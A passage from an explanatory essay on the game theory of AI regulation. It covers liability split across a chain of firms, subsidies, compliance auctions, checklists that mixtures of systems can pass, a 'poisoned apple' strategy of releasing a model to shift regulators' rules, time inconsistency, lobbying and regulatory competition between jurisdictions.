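Whether a weak standard backfires may therefore depend on how firms pay for models. The risk of this is greatest when a long contract fixes the price in advance and the provider can change the model later.

In Tsoy's model, the chance of an accident falls as firms train on more safety data, but each extra example helps less than the last. The provider's data benefit every customer. A customer's data benefit only that customer, but suit its task better. Competition leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

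Strict standards reduce profits in this model, so they may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy limits the analysis to less severe errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice. The model's accident formula comes from research on how errors shrink with more data, and there is little reason to expect it to describe catastrophes.

### Liability shared along a chain

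A regulator can also let firms choose their own precautions but make them pay for the harm they cause. This works like the earlier tax on harm when there is only one firm, but with several, the regulator or the courts have to decide how much each one pays.

Suppose one company's AI agent places orders through another company's agent, and a mistake causes €1 million of damage. Each company can spend €80,000 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points. Each precaution prevents €100,000 of expected damage, so both are worth taking. But if the companies share liability equally, each precaution reduces the expected liability of the company that takes it by only €50,000, so neither company takes one.

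Making one company fully liable gets that company to act, but not the other. A company takes its precaution only if its share of liability is above 80 per cent, and two shares that add up to 100 per cent can't both be that large. Charging each company for the full damage, with one payment to the victim and the other to the state, would get both to act. But the companies would together pay €2 million for damage of €1 million, which would give them a strong shared interest in hiding accidents.

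Alternatively, a court could hold a company liable only if it failed to take the precaution. This avoids double payment, but the court must find out what each company did. Courts often can't observe precautions directly, so a company with better records may escape liability.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents and finds results similar to those when only its customers bear the cost. This makes sense if the firms can renegotiate, because a liable provider will charge more, and customers who bear less of the cost of accidents will accept a higher fee. Parties that never negotiate, such as a developer and a stranger harmed by its system, can't adjust in this way.

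Liability is least effective at preventing the largest harms. A firm with assets of €10 billion can't pay for damage of €50 billion, so it will take precautions as if the damage were at most €10 billion. Regulators can make up for this by requiring insurance or setting standards in advance.

### Subsidies and charges

A subsidy could also solve the generalist and specialist's problem. In the original example, where they split revenue equally, the government could pay each firm 0.5 for every unit of safety it contributes. With the subsidy, each firm gets the full benefit of its own work and contributes 0.5. Final safety reaches 1, as in the last row of the table, but the government pays out 0.5, as much as the two firms together earn before the subsidy.

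A charge of 0.5 for every unit by which a firm falls short of a contribution of 0.5 has the same effect on both firms' decisions as the subsidy. If the firms respond as predicted, the government pays nothing and collects nothing. Subsidies may still be preferable when the government wants to keep a struggling firm in the market. Both schemes require the government to measure each firm's contribution, whereas a standard for the final product requires it only to test the product.

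### Rewarding the more compliant models

A minimum standard gives firms no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest that would. Developers submit models to a regulator, which rejects those below the standard. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. Developers that lose may still sell their models.

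Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their money back. Each developer's bid is what it spends on compliance. Suppose that every developer meets the standard and that the bonus is worth between €0 and €10 million to each, with all values equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values the bonus at v million spends an extra

> v²/20 million euros.

A developer that values the bonus at €6 million spends €1.8 million beyond the minimum. It wins 60 per cent of the time, so its expected bonus is worth €3.6 million and its average gain after the extra spending is €1.8 million. Developers that value the bonus more spend more and win more often.

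The bonus can also bring in developers that would otherwise stay out. If meeting the standard costs a developer €7 million and selling the model is worth €6 million, it would lose €1 million by taking part. With the contest, it expects to gain €0.8 million instead.

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raised compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with simpler schemes. But a scheme that offers a bonus should do better than one that offers only permission to sell. To justify the auction, the regulator would need to know whether it could get the same improvement by spending the money another way, such as on a fixed payment for every model above a second, higher standard.

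The proof assumes that higher compliance always costs more and that every developer faces the same costs. In practice, one developer may have found a cheaper way to make its models safer, and spending would then be a poor guide to safety. The regulator also needs a single compliance score. Bornstein and colleagues say it can combine several measures into one, but developers will then concentrate on whichever is cheapest to improve.

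### Requirements that a mixture can pass

A regulator that wants to avoid this kind of trade may instead require a model to pass every item on a checklist. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, show that incentives alone cannot enforce some checklists, even when they could enforce each item separately.

In this model, a developer knows how its system tends to perform, but the regulator sees only test results, which depend partly on luck. To enter the market, the developer pays a fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn for each possible test result. The regulator wants to offer licences that let every compliant developer, but no non-compliant one, expect to earn more than the fee. Non-compliant developers would then choose to stay out.

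Suppose a system must answer correctly more than 70 per cent of the time for each of two groups of patients. System A is right 90 per cent of the time for the first group and 60 per cent for the second. System B is right 60 per cent of the time for the first group and 90 per cent for the second, so both systems fail. But if the developer tosses a coin to decide which system answers each patient, the combination is right 75 per cent of the time for each group and passes.

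The expected income from any licence is an average over the possible test results, so the coin-tossing developer would expect to earn halfway between what A and B would expect to earn with the same licence. If this is more than the fee, at least one of A and B would also expect to earn more than the fee. The regulator therefore has to either admit a system that fails the requirement or exclude a combination that meets it.

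Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. This means that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail, and that results on the boundary must count as failing. A requirement that covered only the first group would meet this condition, because mixing two systems below 70 per cent can't produce one above it, but a requirement that covered both groups would not.

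The regulator can restore it by also excluding every mixture of systems that fail. In the example, it would have to require the accuracies for the two groups to add up to more than 170 per cent, which would exclude a system that is right 84 per cent of the time for both groups, although the original requirement was only 70 per cent. It could instead require the average to exceed 70 per cent, but this would admit a system that is right 95 per cent of the time for one group and 50 per cent for the other.

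Singh and colleagues describe the mixture as a way around the rule because the developer has not improved either system. This is debatable in the example. If the regulator wants patients in both groups to get correct answers more than 70 per cent of the time, the mixture achieves that. The mixture would be an evasion if the regulator cared about how reliably a system treats each patient, but then the regulator should test for that directly. The theorem also covers only incentives that work through expected income, and a regulator with access to the systems could reject A and B outright.

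### A release that changes the rules

In this section so far, the regulator has moved first, but developers can also act before a regulator chooses its rules. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) allows either side to be the leader. It matches one order of play to civil uses of AI and the other to military and safety-critical uses.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, show how a firm could gain from releasing an AI model that nobody ends up using. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator chooses the rules of the bargaining, such as how many rounds there are and whether messages may accompany offers, and wants the result to be as fair as possible. In one example, four models are available at first, and Alice then releases a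 fifth:

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After the release, with new rules | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to the next best rules. Under these, neither party wants to use the new model, but Alice is better off than before and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the poisoned apple effect.

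They looked for the effect in an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, traded and tried to persuade each other. They compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 possible releases. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of these cases were poisoned apples. After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best available.

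Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the effect's share of the cases in which one party gained and the other lost rose from 25 to 41 per cent. The regulator in the example could ban the new model and return to perfect fairness, but a regulator already using its only ban on another model would have to lift that ban first. After the release, the regulator may also find a fairer combination of rules and bans that happens to hurt Bob. A regulator that could ban one additional model after every release would never have to accept a less fair outcome than before.

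These results show that the effect can arise with real language models, but not that any firm has used it. The researchers added models to the list one at a time and did not ask whether a developer would want to release them. A developer planning such a release would have to predict how two parties would choose among all the available models under every possible set of rules. The regulator in the example also changes its rules for a very small gain, raising fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. Real regulators can rarely measure fairness that precisely, and a regulator that changed its rules only for larger gains would be harder to manipulate this way.

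### Threats a government would rather not carry out

A regulator can avoid some manipulation by committing to its rules in advance, but it may later want to break that commitment. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this problem time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but it will want to protect any houses that are built, so people who expect this will build anyway.

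A government that licenses AI systems could face the same problem. Suppose it announces that it will block any system built without a certain precaution, which costs the developer €20 million. The system is worth €80 million to the country, but without the precaution it causes €50 million of harm. If the developer skips the precaution, the government can block the system and get nothing, or allow it for a net benefit of €30 million. The government will be tempted to allow it, and a developer that foresees this saves €20 million by skipping the precaution. The country then gains €30 million instead of the €60 million it would have gained with the precaution, after subtracting the precaution's cost.

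Reputation can make it worthwhile for a government to block a system. Blocking the first system loses the government €30 million, but if this persuades the next developer to take the precaution, the government recovers that amount, and it gains more with every developer after that. The argument is weaker if there are only a few large developers and each system seems too valuable to block.

Governments may also want to tighten rules after firms have invested. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once an invention exists, the public would benefit from free access to it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invest less. Similarly, a government that promised firms a lower standard in return for early spending on safety could later raise the standard because the spending had made a higher one cheaper to meet. Firms that expect this will delay the spending.

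Governments can make their promises more credible by writing penalties into law or giving enforcement to an independent agency. Both measures make mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback when technology changes quickly. In Shapira and colleagues' simulations, a regulator that fixed its rules permanently would often have had the wrong ones after a single release.

### What each firm would lobby for

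Firms can also try to influence the government's choice before it commits. Based on their earnings in the table of standards, each would prefer the regulator to put the burden on the other. The generalist earns the most, 0.414, under a strict standard for the final product alone, while the specialist earns the most, 0.313, if the regulator covers only the generalist. A developer of general-purpose models that urges governments to regulate how people use AI, rather than the underlying technology, may therefore be sincere, but it would also profit from the policy.

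Both firms would still choose the pair of standards in the last row over no regulation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies have openly called for regulation. A regulator can't conclude from such calls that the proposed standards are strict enough, since firms can support a rule to burden a rival or supplier.

Successful lobbying in effect changes the leader's objective. In the earlier tax example, a tax of 4 per unit led the follower to choose the best level of activity. Suppose lobbying leads the government to add 20 per cent of the firm's after-tax profit to its measure of welfare. The tax that maximises this new measure is 2.5. The firm then increases its activity from 6 units to 7.5, and true welfare falls from 18 to about 16.9. Better forecasting would not prevent this loss, because the government already predicts the firm's response correctly.

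### Rival jurisdictions

A developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. In the same tax example, the firm earns 18 after a tax of 4, but it would earn 50 in a country with no tax. If moving costs 10, it will leave unless it can earn at least 40 at home. The highest tax at which it stays is about 1.06, and welfare at that tax is 13.7.

The country has to accept this lower welfare or lose the firm. If the harm stays where the firm is, losing the firm leaves the country with zero welfare from this activity. If the harm crosses borders, as it might with an AI system that helps criminals attack computers anywhere, the country would still suffer the harm after the firm left but would receive no profit or tax. Rival governments could do better by agreeing on a common tax of 4, but each would then have a reason to undercut the others to attract firms.

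Relocating is less likely to help a developer avoid rules that depend on where it sells. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a developer can avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. A large market's rules can also raise standards elsewhere. If a separate, less safe version for other countries would cost a developer €50 million to maintain and save only €30 million in compliance costs, the developer will sell the safer version everywhere.

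Rules based on users' nationality can be harder to apply. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and it later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. A government can fine a developer within its jurisdiction, but neither the government nor the developer can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.
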